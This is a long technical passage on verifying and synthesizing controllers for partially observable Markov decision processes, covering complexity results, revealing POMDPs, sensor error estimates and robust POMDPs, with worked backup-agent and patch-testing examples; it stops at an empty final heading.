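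Restricting the agent to finite memory doesn't change the answer to the limit-sure question about reaching a target. Suppose a controller with unlimited memory reaches the target with probability 0.99. Then, for some finite n, it reaches the target within n steps with probability at least 0.989. A finite-memory controller can copy its behavior for those n steps and then act arbitrarily. Finite-memory controllers can therefore achieve every limit-sure guarantee of reaching a target, so the question is exactly as hard as with unlimited memory.

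Long-run averages follow a similar pattern. *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics* (Chatterjee and Chmelík, 2014) gives every transition a reward between 0 and 1 and asks whether the average reward over an infinite run can reach a required level with probability 1. If the required average is 1, the question is EXPTIME-complete for controllers with finite memory and undecidable for those with unlimited memory. If the required average may be lower, it is undecidable even for finite-memory controllers.

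### When the memory size is fixed in advance

An engineer can avoid undecidability by fixing the number of memory states, n, before searching for a controller. If the search fails, that rules out only controllers of that size. In the six-state example, the search finds nothing with n = 1 but finds the alternating controller with n = 2.

Fixing the number of memory states, n, turns the problem into a search for a memoryless controller. *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (2025) describes the usual construction, which makes n copies of the POMDP, one for each memory state, and lets the agent observe which copy it is in. The new model has n·|S| states and n times as many observations. A memoryless controller for the new model corresponds to a controller with n memory states for the original POMDP.

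If the controller must be deterministic, meaning that it never chooses at random, the problem is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest of these. Here the proposed solution is a controller, and the program checks it by analyzing its Markov chain. This assumes that n is at most polynomial in the size of the model, since otherwise writing the controller down could take too long. The search remains difficult because there are so many candidates. With five memory states, ten observations and four actions, there are 4⁵ ways to choose the actions and 5⁵⁰ ways to choose the updates, or about 9 × 10³⁷ controllers.

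For controllers that may choose at random, the complexity depends on the guarantee. *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs* (Chatterjee, Chmelík and Davies, 2015) proves that finding a memoryless controller that reaches a target almost surely is NP-complete. The exact probabilities don't matter, so a solution only has to list which actions the controller may take after each observation. It is correct if every state that the run can then reach still has a path to the target, which never needs more than |S| steps. The paper translates these conditions into a formula of true-or-false variables and uses a SAT solver to search for values that make the formula true. The translation also works for small fixed memories. For parity conditions, the recurrent-class test also needs only the graph, so the almost-sure question for a fixed memory size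 is in NP too.

With a probability threshold, the exact values do matter. Suppose that an agent with one memory state and no useful observations has to take action a and then take b in at least one of the next two steps. If it takes a with probability p at every step, it succeeds with probability

p · (1 − p²).

A deterministic controller always takes the same action and always fails. The best random one has p = 1/√3, about 0.577, and succeeds 38.5% of the time. *Human-in-the-Loop Synthesis for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2018) describes this effect as randomisation simulating memory to a certain extent. With two memory states, the agent can take a first and b afterwards, so it always succeeds.

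No fraction equals 1/√3, which may be one reason guessing and checking is harder here. In general, every probability in the controller is an unknown, and the success probability solves equations that multiply these unknowns together. *Permissive Finite-State Controllers of POMDPs using Parameter Synthesis* (2017) shows that choosing the controller is exactly as hard as choosing values for unknown transition probabilities in a Markov chain.

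Both problems amount to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in the real numbers. Computer scientists call this problem the existential theory of the reals, and write ∃R for the class of problems that reduce to it. This class contains NP and lies within PSPACE. For discounted rewards, where later rewards count for less, *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs* (2011) showed that the search for random controllers is NP-hard and in PSPACE, and that putting it in NP would settle long-standing open problems. According to the survey *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (2022), finding a random controller of fixed size that reaches a target with a required probability is ∃R-complete, so it is among the hardest problems in that class.

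The problem is hard because of the number of unknown probabilities. *On the Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2019) notes that the problem for Markov chains can be solved in polynomial time if that number is fixed. Adding memory states increases it. In a navigation example in the 2022 survey, a memoryless controller took about 20 seconds to compute and one with five memory states took about five minutes, but the larger controller's average route was half as long.

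The difficulty disappears if the run has a fixed number of steps and the controller can also read a clock. The agent with one memory state can then use a different probability at each step, and it succeeds with probability p₁ · (1 − p₂ · p₃). This expression is linear in each probability separately, so some optimal solution sets each one to 0 or 1. Here, one such solution takes a at the first step and b at the second. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine et al., 2026) uses this kind of argument to show that some deterministic controller is always optimal in this setting, for any fixed memory size, and that the problem is NP-complete.

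They also find that random choices become necessary again if the controller has to do well in the worst of several possible environments. If action a is right in one environment and b in the other, either fixed choice fails completely in one of them, while a coin toss is right half the time in both. This worst-case problem is ∃R-complete in general, but extra memory can make it easier for an agent that observes nothing. With k possible environments, there is a best plan that picks at random among at most k fixed sequences of actions, and k memory states are enough to remember which one it picked. The problem is only NP-complete if the agent has at least k memory states. It is ∃R-complete if it also includes agents with slightly fewer states, even 99% of k.

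## Agents that are sometimes told the exact state

A backup agent without progress reports fails with probability 1 under every finite-memory controller, because it can never be certain that a backup is complete. Occasional truthful reports are enough to change this.

Suppose, as before, that an unfinished backup finishes with probability ½ in each waiting step. If the backup is complete at the end of a waiting step, the backup program reports completion with probability 1/10. It never reports completion for an unfinished backup. With the two-state controller that waits for a report and then rotates, the Markov chain has four triples, which form a single recurrent class. This class includes "just rotated", which has priority 0, but not "data lost", so the controller meets the full requirement with probability 1.

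The agent waits 11 steps per rotation on average, 2 for the backup to finish and 9 more for the report. The fixed-wait controller with k = 10 waits almost as long and needs eleven memory states, but has only a 38% chance of surviving 1,000 rotations. If reports arrive with probability r instead of 1/10, the average wait is 1 + 1/r steps. Rarer reports make the agent slower, but its probability of success stays 1 as long as r is above zero.

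This works only if the agent always waits for the report. If it also rotates after 20 steps without a report, the average wait drops to 9.6 steps, but each rotation is premature with probability 1/2²⁰, so the agent is certain to lose data eventually. This risk is the same as that of the fixed-wait controller with k = 20, because an unfinished backup never triggers a report.

### Weakly and strongly revealing POMDPs

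Belly and colleagues define two classes of POMDP in which the agent regains full knowledge of the state again and again:

- A POMDP is weakly revealing if, under every controller, the belief support shrinks to a single state infinitely often with probability 1.
- A POMDP is strongly revealing if every possible transition can also happen with a signal that identifies the new state. If action a can lead from s to s′, there must be a signal that has positive probability on that transition and that a never produces when it leads to any other state.

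Every strongly revealing POMDP is also weakly revealing. A program can check the strong property in polynomial time by going through the transitions, but checking the weak property is EXPTIME-complete. In a weakly revealing POMDP, the agent may have to combine many signals to work out the state. Belly and colleagues construct one with n + 2 states in which this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 steps, or more than a million for 22 states.

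Whether a model has the strong property depends on how it represents noise. If the state determines the observation, a state that is sometimes revealed is always revealed, so a model with the strong property is fully observable, as Bovy and colleagues note. Moving a sensor's randomness into the transitions, as in the patch example, can therefore destroy the property.

The definitions also have to hold for the product with the automaton, since that is where the priorities are. The completion report is not enough, because no signal identifies an unfinished backup or lost data. Suppose instead that after every step, with probability 1/10, the program truthfully reports whether the backup is complete and whether any data has been lost. The product is then strongly revealing. Learning about lost data doesn't make the task easier, because the agent can't undo the loss.

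### A decision process over belief supports

Belly and colleagues replace the POMDP with a finite decision process whose states are the belief supports. The agent can always compute its current support, so this process is fully observable. An action leads from a support to every support that some possible signal could produce, with equal probability. The priority of a support is the smallest priority among its states. (Their paper uses the largest recurring priority, so it takes the largest, but the results below are the same in either convention.)

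With status reports, the backup agent can move between these supports as long as it has certainly not lost any data:

| Support | Priority | After waiting | After rotating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished | 1 | Unfinished, complete, or "unfinished or complete" | Data lost |
| Unfinished or complete | 1 | Unfinished, complete, or "unfinished or complete" | Just rotated, data lost, or "just rotated or data lost" |
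| Complete | 1 | Complete | Just rotated |
| Just rotated | 0 | Unfinished, complete, or "unfinished or complete" | Data lost |

A controller that rotates only from "complete" stays within these four supports and visits "just rotated" infinitely often, so it succeeds.

Without reports, this method can give the wrong answer. For example, suppose an agent alternates between waiting one step and rotating. After every rotation, its support is "just rotated or data lost", which has priority 0. That support recurs forever, so the decision process predicts success. But the agent is certain to lose its data, and the run then never visits "just rotated" again, even though that state stays in the support.

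Revelations prevent this error when the controller chooses its actions from the support alone. Each time the support is a single state q, the belief is the same, so the probabilities of everything that follows are the same too. If the run can reach some state from there, it has the same positive chance of doing so after each return to {q}, so it visits that state infinitely often if {q} recurs infinitely often. Every state in the recurring supports therefore recurs, and the smallest priority in those supports is the right one to use.

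For both classes, a controller that succeeds almost surely in the decision process therefore also does so in the POMDP. For strongly revealing POMDPs, the converse holds for every parity condition. If any controller succeeds almost surely, even one with unlimited memory, then some controller that tracks only the support does too. For weakly revealing POMDPs, the converse holds if the only priorities are 0, 1 and 2, which covers Büchi and coBüchi conditions.

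In these cases the almost-sure question is EXPTIME-complete. A POMDP with n states has at most 2ⁿ − 1 supports, and an algorithm can solve the fully observable process in time polynomial in its size. The controller needs at most one memory state per support, so with ten hidden states it needs at most 1,023, compared with the general bound of 1.2 × 10¹⁸ for two priorities.

Belly and colleagues tested an implementation of the exact algorithm on a revealing version of the tiger problem. Listening gives a correct hint 80% of the time, a wrong hint 15% of the time, and the tiger's exact position 5% of the time. Three standard deep reinforcement learning methods did worse, but they trained for only 10,000 steps with default settings.

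### Where weak revelation is not enough

The almost-sure question is undecidable for weakly revealing POMDPs with priorities 1, 2 and 3. The backup agent with a remote copy shows why the method of tracking supports fails in this case. The agent must keep rotating forever, with only finitely many premature rotations. Premature rotations have priority 1, good rotations have priority 2 and everything else has priority 3.

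Suppose this agent gets no reports, but each waiting step has a 1/10 chance of a power cut, which the agent notices and which restarts the backup. This POMDP is weakly revealing. If the agent waits infinitely often, it will experience infinitely many power cuts, and after each one it knows that the backup is unfinished. If it eventually stops waiting, it knows that all its later rotations are premature.

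The agent can succeed almost surely by waiting for i steps in a row without a power cut before its i-th rotation. As with waits of 1, 2, 3 and so on, the number of premature rotations is then finite with probability 1. But the support is "unfinished or complete" whether the agent has gone one step without a power cut or a hundred, so a controller that tracks only the support can't tell the two cases apart. No finite-memory controller succeeds either.

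Belly and colleagues turn a similar example into an undecidability proof by replacing the waiting steps with a run of a probabilistic automaton. The agent chooses a word for the automaton and tries again if a reset interrupts the run. Resets therefore delay the agent but don't reduce the best probability that the automaton accepts. The same idea shows that limit-sure reachability is undecidable for weakly revealing POMDPs.

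| Question | All POMDPs | Weakly revealing | Strongly revealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost-sure, priorities 0, 1 and 2 | Undecidable | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Almost-sure, any parity condition | Undecidable | Undecidable | EXPTIME-complete |
| Limit-sure, any parity condition | Undecidable | Undecidable | EXPTIME-complete |
| Approximating the best probability of success | Undecidable | Undecidable | Exponential time |

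### Approximating the best probability of success

The last two results for strongly revealing POMDPs come from the 2025 paper by Asadi and colleagues. They prove that in every strongly revealing POMDP, some controller achieves the best possible probability of success. So if controllers can get arbitrarily close to probability 1, one of them reaches it, and the limit-sure and almost-sure questions have the same answer. The answers differ for the original patch test, which isn't strongly revealing. If each test had a 5% chance of giving a conclusive result, the agent could keep testing until it got one and then decide correctly with probability 1.

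To illustrate the proof, suppose the backup agent with status reports takes over from another agent, and there is a 0.2 probability that the other agent has already lost data. If the data is intact, the current backup is equally likely to be unfinished or complete. The highest achievable probability of success is 0.8.

**Reaching a known good state.** A state is good if an agent that knows it is in that state can succeed with probability 1. For the backup agent, the good states are those in which no data has been lost. Asadi and colleagues show that the best probability of satisfying the parity condition equals the best probability of ever knowing that the current state is good.

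With probability 1, every run eventually settles into a set of states and actions that it repeats forever. If that set satisfies the parity condition, an agent that knows it is in one of these states can stay in the set and keep visiting all of it. While the state is hidden, the agent takes only actions that can't lead out of the set. Whenever it learns the state, it heads for the next entry on a list of the set's states and actions.

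**Actions that preserve the value.** Let V(b) be the best probability of success from belief b. An action is reliable if the average of V over the beliefs it can lead to equals V(b). At least one action is always reliable, because V(b) is the highest of these averages over finitely many actions. Waiting is reliable for the backup agent, since a report raises its chance of success to 1 or lowers it to 0, and the average remains 0.8. Rotating at once is not reliable, because half of the intact backups are unfinished and the chance drops to 0.4.

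**Random play.** An agent that takes only reliable actions gives up none of its chance of success, but it might put off the decisive step forever. The proof therefore uses a controller that chooses at random among all the reliable actions. Let δ be the smallest positive probability of any combination of next state and signal. Within |S| + 2 steps, the agent then knows that it is in a good state, or in one from which it can't reach a good state, with probability at least

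q = δ² · (δ/|A|)^|S|.

One factor of δ accounts for the agent learning the current state. From there, a path of at most |S| reliable actions leads to a state where the outcome is decided. At each step, the agent picks the right action with probability at least 1/|A|, and the environment makes the right move and reveals it with probability at least δ. The other factor of δ accounts for the final revelation.

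Such a path must exist, because otherwise the agent could leave some set of states only by taking an unreliable action. From the state in that set with the highest V, every controller that left the set would lose at least some fixed amount of its chance of success, so none could get close to V.

The agent has a probability of at least q of determining the outcome in each block of |S| + 2 steps, so it eventually does so with probability 1. The controller is optimal because the agent's steps before then do not reduce its chance of success.

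**The horizon.** To get within ε of the best probability, it is enough to consider

T = (|S| + 2) · ⌈ln ε / ln(1 − q)⌉

steps, which is roughly (|S| + 2) · ln(1/ε) / q. Because q contains δ to the power |S| + 2, halving δ multiplies the horizon by about 2^(|S|+2).

The backup product has five states and two actions. The probability δ that a waiting step leaves the backup unfinished and a report follows is 0.05. For ε = 0.01, the formula gives 1.3 trillion steps. If reports were half as frequent, it would give 128 times as many. But 44 steps are enough, because the chance of no report in that time is below 1%.

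To find the best probability of reaching a known good state within T steps, an algorithm considers only beliefs whose probabilities are multiples of 1/k, where k = ⌈(T + 1)·|S|/ε⌉. It can't list all the possible histories, because their number is doubly exponential in the size of the model.

With no steps left, the value of a belief is 1 if the agent knows it is in a good state, and 0 otherwise. The algorithm works backwards from there. For each belief on the grid, it rounds each possible new belief to a grid point with the same support, then takes the action with the highest average value. Keeping the same support ensures that it never rounds "almost certain" to "certain". Each rounding changes the value by at most ε/(T + 1), so the total error is at most ε.

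The running time is only exponential in the size of the model, even though T is already exponential. With an error of 0.01 allowed for the horizon and another 0.01 for the grid, the backup example would need about 8 × 10⁵⁷ grid points. The theorem shows that the problem is decidable, but the algorithm is impractical for this example. An approximation also can't determine whether the best probability is at least 0.8 when it is exactly 0.8.

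Bovy and colleagues prove that maximising total reward over a fixed number of steps remains PSPACE-hard in revealing POMDPs, so revelations don't make these tasks easier in the worst case. In their proof, the agent sees the true state half the time, but an optimal controller must also handle runs that end before the agent learns anything.

### Missing, false and forged reports

A sensor that sometimes fails can still satisfy the assumption, provided it never gives a wrong value. *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie, 2026) describes a system with several variables, each with its own sensor that reports either the exact value or nothing. If the sensors fail independently, there is always some chance that they all report at once and reveal the full state. With fifty sensors that each work 90% of the time, this happens in about one step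 in 194. If two sensors share a channel and can never report in the same step, the sensors never all report at once, and the model may not be strongly revealing.

For strongly revealing systems, the same paper proves that approximating the best long-run average reward is EXPTIME-complete. An engineer could in principle use an algorithm for this approximation to calculate whether a more reliable sensor is worth its price.

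The chance of a report must also never disappear. Suppose the reporting program has a 1 in 1,000 chance of crashing permanently during each backup. The agent that waits for a report will then stop rotating after about 1,000 backups on average. It never loses data, but it violates the liveness part of the requirement.

False reports threaten the safety part instead. Suppose an unfinished backup triggers a completion report with probability f after each waiting step. An agent that trusts the first report rotates too early with probability f/(1 + f). With f = 1/10,000, it loses data after about 10,000 rotations on average. It can lower the risk by waiting for several reports, but no finite-memory controller can succeed in the long run, because an unfinished backup could produce any finite series of reports. If f is unknown, the agent can't calculate the risk.

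Under the mathematical definition, a report reveals the state only if it is certain to be right. A completion report that is wrong one time in a million doesn't reveal the state, because "unfinished" stays in the belief support.

Forged reports cause the same problem, and an attacker can time them to do the most damage. A digital signature can stop outsiders from forging reports, but it doesn't help if the backup program is mistaken or compromised. Truthful reports aren't always enough against an opponent. Belly and colleagues show that if a second player also chooses actions that affect the environment, the almost-sure question for coBüchi conditions is undecidable even with strong revelations.

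Their algorithm can also help with a POMDP that isn't revealing. One can add a small chance of an exact state report to every transition and run the algorithm on the new model. If no controller succeeds almost surely there, none does in the original, since an agent could ignore the extra reports. But a controller may succeed almost surely in the new model when none does in the original, as the backup task shows. Belly and colleagues recommend first checking the fully observable version, which takes only polynomial time and can also rule out a controller.

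Some problems with unreliable sensors are tractable instead because the current state, the action and the observation together determine the next state. An agent that learns the state once then knows it from that point on, although it may never learn it. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) shows that an algorithm can approximate the best probability of reaching a target in these models to any precision. The patch test belongs to this class because the patch never changes. The backup task does not, because an agent that knows the backup is unfinished can no longer be sure of this after waiting one step without a report.

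## When the model of the environment or the sensor is wrong

The results so far assume that the engineer knows every transition probability and every sensor error rate. In practice, people estimate these numbers from data with some error, and they may leave out events they have never seen. Either mistake can invalidate a guarantee, but some guarantees are completely unaffected by one of them.

### Wrong probabilities and wrong zeros

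The backup agent's completion reports illustrate both mistakes. If the engineer gets the report rate wrong, only the agent's waiting time changes, but the possibility of a false report that the engineer had ruled out adds a transition to the graph and makes data loss certain.

The same is true when searching for a controller. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020) notes that the probabilities don't affect whether an agent can reach a target almost surely.

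| Guarantee | A possible event has the wrong probability | A possible event is missing from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Sure | No effect | Can break the guarantee |
| Almost-sure, finite memory | No effect | Can break the guarantee |
| Limit-sure | Can break the guarantee | Can break the guarantee |
| Quantitative | Can change the probability of success | Can change the probability of success |

The restriction to finite memory matters because, with the growing waits that Baier and colleagues studied, premature rotations can happen finitely or infinitely often, depending on how likely a backup is to stay unfinished. Limit-sure guarantees can be just as sensitive to probabilities, as in the game that amplifies a small advantage.

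Adding events to the model as a precaution works only for safety properties. For liveness, an event that the model allows but that never happens can be as harmful as a missing one. If the model includes reports that the backup program never sends, the agent waits forever. Liveness can also fail if the event's probability shrinks toward zero. Suppose a report arrives in the i-th step after completion with probability 1/10ⁱ. It could arrive at any step, but there is an 89% chance that it never does.

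Suppose that, after any action in any state, the model's probability for any set of next states and readings is within ε of the true probability. Then the model's probability of success over N steps is within N·ε of the true one, because the model and reality can be simulated side by side so that they diverge with probability at most ε per step. If ε is one in a million, the error over 10,000 steps is at most one percentage point. Infinite runs have no such bound, since a false-report rate of 1 in 10,000 lowers the backup agent's probability of long-run success from 1 to 0.

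### How many trials justify a zero

Suppose an engineer watches unfinished backups for n waiting steps and never sees a false report. If the true rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the engineer can rule out only the rates that make this chance smaller than 5%. Every rate up to

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

remains plausible. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996.

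After 10,000 steps without a false report, the false-report rate could still be 0.03%. At that rate, an agent that trusts the first report has a 5% chance of surviving 10,000 rotations. To support a claim that it survives 1,000 rotations with probability 99%, the engineer needs about 300,000 steps without a false report.

Models usually assign zero probability to many events. If an engineer wants 95% confidence in fifty of these zeros at once, the simplest correction divides the 5% error allowance by fifty. After n trials in which an event never occurs, this raises the upper bound on its probability from 3/n to 6.9/n. The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and that test conditions match those in use.

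The bound gets smaller as n grows but never reaches zero, so justifying a zero probability requires knowledge of how the system works as well as data. For example, a counter that only goes up by one cannot jump from 3 to 7.

### A sensor that can give any reading in any state

A cautious engineer might decide to allow every reading in every state, with tiny probabilities for those that nobody has seen. But the belief support shrinks only when a reading rules out some states. If every state can produce every reading, the update becomes

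B′ = ⋃ over s in B of Supp δ(s, a),

and the reading no longer appears in it.

A sensor that can produce any reading in any state does not help a finite-memory controller give an almost-sure guarantee. If a random number generator replaced the sensor and produced each reading with equal probability, each pair (s, m) of hidden state and memory state could still move to exactly the same pairs (s′, m′). The graph of possible moves would be the same, so the recurrent-class test would give the same answer. For safety, reachability and Büchi conditions, this holds for all controllers, because finite memory is enough whenever an almost-sure guarantee is possible.

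For these conditions, the agent does no better with its observations than without them. The almost-sure question is then the same as for probabilistic automata, which the survey by Chatterjee and colleagues lists as PSPACE-complete rather than EXPTIME-complete.

The sensor can still help with weaker guarantees. Without test results, the patch agent is right at most half the time, but with its noisy test it can get arbitrarily close to certainty.

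A noisy test can also help an agent with unlimited memory satisfy a coBüchi condition. Suppose the patch agent only has to label the patch "good" or "faulty", and may change the label at any time but must be wrong only finitely often. It can keep an unbounded counter, updated after each test, and label the patch "good" when the counter is positive and "faulty" otherwise. For a good patch, the counter rises by 0.8 per test on average, so with probability 1 it is at or below zero only finitely often. A finite-memory controller can't succeed with probability 1, because it would do equally well if the test were replaced by a random number generator, which provides no information about the patch.

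### The patch test with the wrong error rate

The patch agent with k = 3 decides wrongly 0.14% of the time if each test has a 10% error rate. If the true error rate is 30%, the odds of a right decision fall from 9³ to (7/3)³, and the agent is wrong 7.3% of the time.

| True test error | k | Memory states | Wrong decisions | Average number of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 7 | 0.14% | 3.7 |
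| 30% | 3 | 7 | 7.3% | 6.4 |
| 30% | 7 | 15 | 0.26% | 17 |
| 30% | 8 | 17 | 0.11% | 20 |

Restoring the original reliability takes k = 8. If the test is wrong more often than it is right, a larger k makes the agent less reliable. With a test error of 60%, the agent is wrong 77% of the time for k = 3 and 96% for k = 8.

The agent can't tell from its belief that its assumed error rate is wrong. If it assumes that tests err 10% of the time when the true rate is 30%, then at a count of +3 it calculates a 99.86% probability that the patch is good, but the correct figure is 92.7%. It can learn more from how often tests of the same patch disagree. If the error rate is e and the errors are independent, two tests disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), which is 18% for e = 10% and 42% for e = 30%.

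This check fails if the tests share their mistakes. If every repeated test gives the same result as the first, the later tests add no information, and the agent makes a wrong decision 10% of the time for every k. The tests also never disagree, so someone who estimated the error rate only from disagreements would conclude that the test was perfect.

Partly shared errors are harder to notice. Suppose 2% of patches are misleading, so that good ones produce test results like those of ordinary faulty ones, and faulty ones like those of ordinary good ones. Suppose also that each test of an ordinary patch is independently wrong one time in twelve. Across all patches, a single test is still wrong exactly 10% of the time.

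| k | Wrong decisions, independent errors | Wrong decisions, 2% misleading patches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.14% | 2.07% |
| 8 | 0.000002% | 2.00% |

No controller can get below 2%, because a misleading good patch and an ordinary faulty one give indistinguishable results. An engineer can discover the problem by testing patches of known quality many times each, but a thousand tests on ten patches count as only ten trials for this purpose.

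### Error rates from a neural perception system

When an agent sees through a camera and a neural network, engineers can estimate the error rates from a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often the network gives each output for each true state. Dividing each true state's row by its total gives estimates of the probabilities Z(s′, a)(z). This assumes that the probabilities depend only on the true state.

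Corina Păsăreanu and colleagues used this method in a 2023 case study of TaxiNet, a neural network that uses camera images to estimate how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centre line and which way it is pointing. They replaced the camera and the network with probabilities from confusion matrices, then used PRISM to analyse the whole system, including the controller that steers the aircraft.

A model of this kind can contain both errors from the patch example. If an output never occurs in a matrix row that covers 1,000 images, its true rate could still be 0.3%. The matrix also counts each image separately, but a moving aircraft takes many similar images in succession, so glare that causes a wrong estimate in one image will probably cause one in the next. A model can represent this with a hidden state for glare, but the engineer then needs data on how long glare lasts.

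### Robust POMDPs

Instead of choosing one number for each probability, an engineer can give a range. A robust POMDP has a set P(s, a) of possible distributions over the next state for each state s and action a. Latha, Reji and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, treat the environment as an opponent that picks from these sets. The best guaranteed probability of satisfying a requirement W is

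sup over σ of inf over π of P^(σ,π)(W),

where σ ranges over the agent's controllers and π over the environment's ways of choosing. A sensor's error rates can vary in the same way, since the last reading can be part of the state.

If the patch test's error rate can be anywhere from 10% to 30%, the worst case is 30% on every test. The counter therefore decides correctly with probability at least 92.7% when k = 3 and at least 99.89% when k = 8.

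Latha and colleagues make two assumptions about the sets. Each P(s, a) is a polytope, meaning all mixtures of finitely many vertex distributions. The sets are also rectangular, so the environment's choice for one state and action doesn't restrict its choice for another. The environment may also choose again at every step, after it learns the agent's action.

Letting an unknown probability take a new value at every step can make the analysis pessimistic. Suppose two packets must take the same route, and a router sends each by route 1 with an unknown probability p between 0.4 and 0.6.

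| Assumption about p | Guaranteed chance that the routes match |
|---|---|
| Fixed, either 0.4 or 0.6 | 52% |
| Fixed, anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 | 50% |
| May change after the first packet | 40% |

In the last row, the environment makes whichever route the first packet took less likely for the second. If p is fixed, the 40% guarantee is valid but lower than necessary. Latha and colleagues leave non-rectangular sets to future work.

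### Robust POMDPs as games

A partially observable stochastic game has two players, each of whom may see only part of the state. Latha and colleagues prove that the robust POMDPs they consider are equivalent to such games, so an algorithm or hardness proof for either problem also applies to the other.

Splitting each step into two moves turns a robust POMDP into a game. The agent picks action a in state s, which leads to a new state (s, a). The opponent then picks a vertex of P(s, a), the set of possible distributions over the next state, and the next state is drawn from the distribution at that vertex. The opponent can produce any distribution in the set by choosing among the vertices at random. In the patch test, the opponent chooses between error rates of 10% and 30% after each "test" action.

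The opposite direction is harder because of timing. In a game, the opponent gets an observation after the agent's move and before making its own, but the environment in a robust POMDP must choose as soon as the agent acts. The proof therefore adds a dummy state before each of the opponent's moves. The agent has only one action there, and the environment gets the observation the opponent would have had.

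Both translations take time linear in the size of the model, including the list of vertices, which can be very long. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Qualitative Analysis of ω-Regular Objectives on Robust MDPs* that translating into a game makes the model exponentially larger for common kinds of uncertainty set.

The equivalence gives the following results for controllers with unlimited memory. "NP ∩ coNP" means that yes and no answers both have proofs checkable in polynomial time, although nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for these problems.

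| Requirement and guarantee | Agent and environment see the state | Only the environment sees the state | Both see only part of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety: sure, almost-sure or limit-sure | Linear time | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Reachability: sure | Linear time | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Reachability: almost-sure | Linear time | EXPTIME-complete | Open |
| Reachability: limit-sure | Linear time | Undecidable | Undecidable |
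| Büchi: sure | Quadratic time | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Büchi: almost-sure | Quadratic time | EXPTIME-complete | Open |
| Büchi: limit-sure | Quadratic time | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| coBüchi: sure | Quadratic time | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| coBüchi: almost-sure or limit-sure | Quadratic time | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Parity: sure | NP ∩ coNP | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
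| Parity: almost-sure or limit-sure | NP ∩ coNP | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Any of these: quantitative | NP ∩ coNP | Undecidable | Undecidable |

An adversarial environment that sees everything and picks the probabilities can force the agent to accept a weaker guarantee. However, deciding whether the agent can achieve an almost-sure or limit-sure guarantee remains in the same complexity classes as for ordinary POMDPs.

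*The Complexity of Partial-observation Stochastic Parity Games With Finite-memory Strategies* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2014) proved that deciding whether an agent with finite memory can satisfy a parity condition almost surely, or with positive probability, is EXPTIME-complete in games where the opponent sees everything. The translation by Latha and colleagues keeps finite-memory controllers finite-memory, so this result also holds for the corresponding robust POMDPs.

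### The two open entries

The open entries depend on Latha and colleagues' definition of a controller, which lets the agent use only its past observations to choose an action. If it picks an action at random, it can't later take into account which one it picked. For agents that can, the survey by Chatterjee and colleagues lists both problems for games as 2EXPTIME-complete, the counterpart of EXPTIME-complete for doubly exponential time. A software agent can usually log its own actions, so the open entries are less of an obstacle for it.

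For agents that can't use a record of their random choices, and for those that never choose at random, both questions still appear to be open. The follow-up by Latha, Žikelić and colleagues (2026), *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs*, deals with rewards instead. *Partial-Observation Stochastic Games* (2011) shows that exponential memory is enough for reaching a target if only the agent has a limited view. When both sides have a limited view, finite memory is still enough, but the number of memory states can grow faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. Controllers that track only the belief support are not sufficient, although an earlier paper relied on them when it claimed a doubly exponential algorithm.

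### How much uncertainty is harmless

When the agent sees the state, the algorithm by Asadi and colleagues needs only yes-or-no answers about the uncertainty sets. One such question is whether the agent has an action that leads to a given set of states with positive probability under every distribution the environment could choose.

In one example, an action has two possible outcomes with probability ½ each, and the true probabilities may lie up to a distance of 0.2 from (½, ½). Each outcome then has a probability of at least about 0.36, so this uncertainty can't change the almost-sure answer. The distance would have to reach about 0.71 before either outcome could have probability zero. The paper also proves that the almost-sure and limit-sure answers always agree when the agent sees the state.

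### Checking one controller against every model in the set

Fixing a finite-memory controller in a robust POMDP gives a robust Markov chain, in which only the environment still has choices. *Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) shows how to compute the worst-case probability of a parity condition on such a chain in polynomial time. Checking a given controller against infinitely many models is therefore tractable, even though finding a controller that reaches a required probability is undecidable.

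The algorithm first looks for sets of states in which the environment can keep the run forever while visiting every state infinitely often. If the smallest priority in such a set is odd, the environment can make the run fail with probability 1 from there. If it is even, the algorithm removes the states with that priority and searches the remaining ones again. (The paper uses the largest recurring priority, but the procedure is the same.)

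It then calculates the highest probability with which the environment can steer the run into one of these losing sets. Let x(v) be the expected number of visits to state v, and f(v, w) the expected number of moves from v to w. The environment's distribution at v is f(v, ·)/x(v), and it has to satisfy the linear inequalities that define the uncertainty set:

A · f(v, ·)/x(v) ≤ b.

The unknown x(v) in the denominator would make this difficult to solve, but multiplying by x(v) gives

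A · f(v, ·) ≤ x(v) · b,

which is linear in all the unknowns. The other conditions are also linear. The moves out of v must add up to x(v), and x(v) must equal the number of arrivals, plus one if the run starts there. A standard linear programming solver can therefore find the worst case.

Suppose the false-report rate for the backup agent that trusts completion reports may be anything from 0 to 1 in 10,000. The worst-case probability of long-run success is then 0, because the environment can reach the losing set "data lost" with probability 1. If the rate is exactly 0, the worst-case probability is 1, provided that the chances of completion and of a true report can't be 0.

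### A short list of possible models

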